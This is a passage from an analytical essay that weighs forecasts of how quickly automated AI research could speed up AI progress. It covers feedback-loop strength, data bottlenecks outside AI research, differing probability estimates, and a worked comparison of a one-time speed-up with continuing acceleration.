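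Whether models can supply that much labour soon enough depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cotra's tenfold uplift implies about 9% more labour per point on the index. At 4.5 points per doubling of software, that gives a loop strength of about 1.07 if β is 0.25 and about 0.53 if β is 0.5. If compute stopped growing, progress would slow down with β at 0.5. It would accelerate with β at 0.25, but each doubling of software would take only about 1% less time than the one before. The explosive growth in the extrapolation requires later points to add more labour than earlier ones, which the AI Futures Project's fourth method also assumes. That may happen if AI learns the parts of research that people still do, because those parts would then no longer slow down the rest.

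Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence against rapid compounding. Many people, Tadepalli included, had stopped counting it among the leading companies because they expected stronger internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Google's Gemini 4 models have since done very well on benchmarks, even though DeepMind's published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI labour already decided who was ahead, a company whose AI was weaker at research should have found it hard to catch up.

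This is a fair point about the past six months, but it is less convincing for the coming year, because a company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work. Tadepalli also accepts that DeepMind's internal models are probably still behind, and these are the ones that matter for a feedback loop.

### The step beyond AI research

Even if AI research speeds up as much as Cotra's extrapolation implies, it might only produce AI that is superb at AI research, which falls well short of superintelligence. In an essay of 22 November, Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research and has no bearing on whether that automation leads to superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate its own research, but they doubt that automated researchers could then get the data they need about other fields.

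Data might be a bottleneck in fields other than AI research. An AI researcher can test a new training method on a computer, but finding out whether a treatment works in patients, or whether a reorganisation helps a company, requires waiting to see what happens in the real world. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed similarly argues that the data for superintelligence in most fields besides coding will come only from using AI throughout the economy. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not examined it closely, and mainly argues that METR's report should not change the mind of anyone who already believed in one.

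That seems right. Mowshowitz writes that once a company has a superhuman AI researcher, the company can use it to build better AI and will "quickly end up" with AI that can do everything else. This may be true, but it assumes the link that Tadepalli says needs an argument. The ECI doesn't supply one, since most of its benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable answers.

A related worry is about tasks that are hard to check in any field. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. If the gap keeps growing, automated research could produce enormous gains in mathematics and programming while AI remained mediocre at management. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the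 speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, which could be true even if superintelligence arrived next year.

#### Patel's replies

Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers the worry about checkable tasks by listing measures of general ability that a computer can score. These include how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. AI researchers could improve such scores without knowing anything about medicine or management.

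He also argues that better learning methods tend to be useful well beyond their original task. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it later proved just as useful for generating text and images. Developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, then found them helpful in many other areas.

The machine-learning researcher Cindy Wu replies that choosing the measure is most of the work. A measure has to capture what people want and be hard to game, and a researcher who picks a bad one can raise the score for months without making the AI more useful. Patel's examples are good, but someone has to notice when a high score no longer means what it used to, which takes judgment.

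Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. They found that better data accounted for more of the improvement in pre-training, the first stage of training, than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in the subjects the text covers, so an automated AI researcher probably could too.

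This weakens the claim that every new field needs its own experts to produce data, at least in pre-training. It applies less to knowledge that nobody has written down, because filtering can only select existing text, and artificial text about medicine can't reveal how a new drug affects patients. Patel also points out that GPT-6 is much better than GPT-3 at almost everything, although he still can't use it as his video editor. He predicts that automated research will produce as much progress again in a single year. But companies used far more compute on GPT-6 than on GPT-3, so the comparison shows that AI can improve broadly, but not that research alone could produce the same improvement on a fixed stock of chips.

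#### How much slow judgment would delay

In *AI Takeoff*, the forecaster ronbodkin (2026) tried to estimate how much difference hard-to-check work would make by altering the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgment. The first is choosing small experiments whose gains hold up when the company repeats them at full scale. AI can practise this because the full-scale experiment shows whether the choice was good. The second is knowing whether the measured gain has any real value, which is much harder to learn.

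In the main version, the first kind of judgment improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and the second by 0.5. (A standard deviation here measures how much human researchers differ in ability.) The model then predicts that AI that beats top experts at virtually everything will arrive in February 2029, or in June 2027 if both kinds of judgment improve by 3.

So if one kind of judgment improves at a sixth of the speed, the result arrives 20 months later. That delay matters a great deal to anyone preparing for superintelligence, but it would hardly reassure someone who expected it to take decades. Nobody has measured the 0.5, though, and a field in which AI could make almost no progress without years of real-world data would take longer. In this model, as in the AI Futures Project's, compute keeps growing on a fixed path, at about 180% a year, so neither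 model can show whether progress would accelerate if compute stopped growing.

### Erdil's lower estimate

In late November, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil said they disagreed mainly about the software-only singularity, in which AI would use a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of outside data more and more efficiently. He said efficiency would have to keep improving through many factors of ten and bring something like ten years of progress in six months.

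Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability, and suggested a 10 to 20% chance within three years. According to Patel's summary, Erdil gives around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil's 10 to 20% is the chance that full automation comes soon and then leads to an explosion, whereas Davidson's "could still go either way" is about the chance of an explosion given full automation. If Erdil put the chance of automating AI research within three years at 40% (an invented figure), his 10 to 20% would imply a 25 to 50% chance of an explosion given automation. The upper end of that range would fit Davidson's verdict. Much of the apparent gap between the two may therefore be about timelines, on which Davidson has changed his mind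 more.

Kokotajlo replied that AI companies seem close to automating their research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a lot once they have. As it does, he expects the limitations of current AI to disappear, including its need for far more data than a person would require to learn the same thing. This is convincing for limitations that don't hold back AI research itself. But if the need for data is what stops progress from accelerating, AI would have to solve that problem without the help of that acceleration, at something closer to the earlier pace.

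According to Patel, the two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needs a workable plan on either estimate.

### Faster progress without an explosion

Davidson ends by noting that full automation would make AI progress much faster even if progress did not keep accelerating. Forethought credits Greenblatt with the same point, and its speed-up calculator shows where the extra speed would come from.

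After full automation, the research workforce grows as fast as the company can add chips to run it, rather than as fast as it can hire. Bigger training runs also make each AI researcher better. The feedback loop amplifies this growth, even if the loop's strength is below 1.

Suppose labour and compute matter equally and each grows by the same percentage a year. If automation doubles the growth rate of labour, total research effort grows 1.5 times as fast. A loop strength of 0.5 then doubles the result, so software improves three times as fast as before. If software accounts for half of all progress and compute growth for the other half, overall progress is twice as fast.

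Those inputs are invented, but Davidson's quick best guesses gave a similar answer. In his calculation, software improved 3.3 times as fast and overall progress was 2.1 times as fast. In his first version, he predicted that progress would become "2-3x" faster and linked to this calculation as one of two sources.

The figure now looks somewhat low, or at least easy to misread. If METR is right, Anthropic has already doubled its pace while people still do much of the work. Part of that gain may be temporary, because AI can take over coding only once, whereas the calculator estimates a pace that could last as long as compute keeps growing. Full automation would follow months or years of partial automation, which would already have used up some of the easiest ideas, so the speedup from the pace just before it may be smaller than a comparison with a company of human researchers suggests. If chips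 have become scarce by then, the calculator's factor will multiply a slower starting pace. Davidson's revised wording, "much faster", is easier to defend.

Two hypothetical companies show the difference between a one-time speed-up and continuing acceleration. Both automate their research on the same day and immediately progress 2.1 times as fast as they would have without AI. Both keep adding chips. The first company stays at that speed, so it takes 5.7 months to make each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The second also takes 5.7 months for the first year's worth, but each further year's worth takes 20% less time than the one before.

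| Time since full automation | Progress after a one-time speed-up | Progress with continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.1 years' worth | 2.4 years' worth |
| 24 months | 4.2 years' worth | 8.2 years' worth |

After a year, it would be hard to tell the two companies apart using noisy benchmark scores. After two years, the second company would have made nearly twice as much progress as the first. If the pattern continued, its progress would become infinite after 29 months, so something would have to interrupt it before then. The time it takes to train each new model might do so. Davidson and Eth considered this as a possible bottleneck in Forethought's 2025 report on automated research.

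The first company's models would still improve very quickly. If the old pace was 14 points a year on the ECI, they would gain about 59 points in two years. By comparison, the best score rose by 48 points between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2's record in November 2026.
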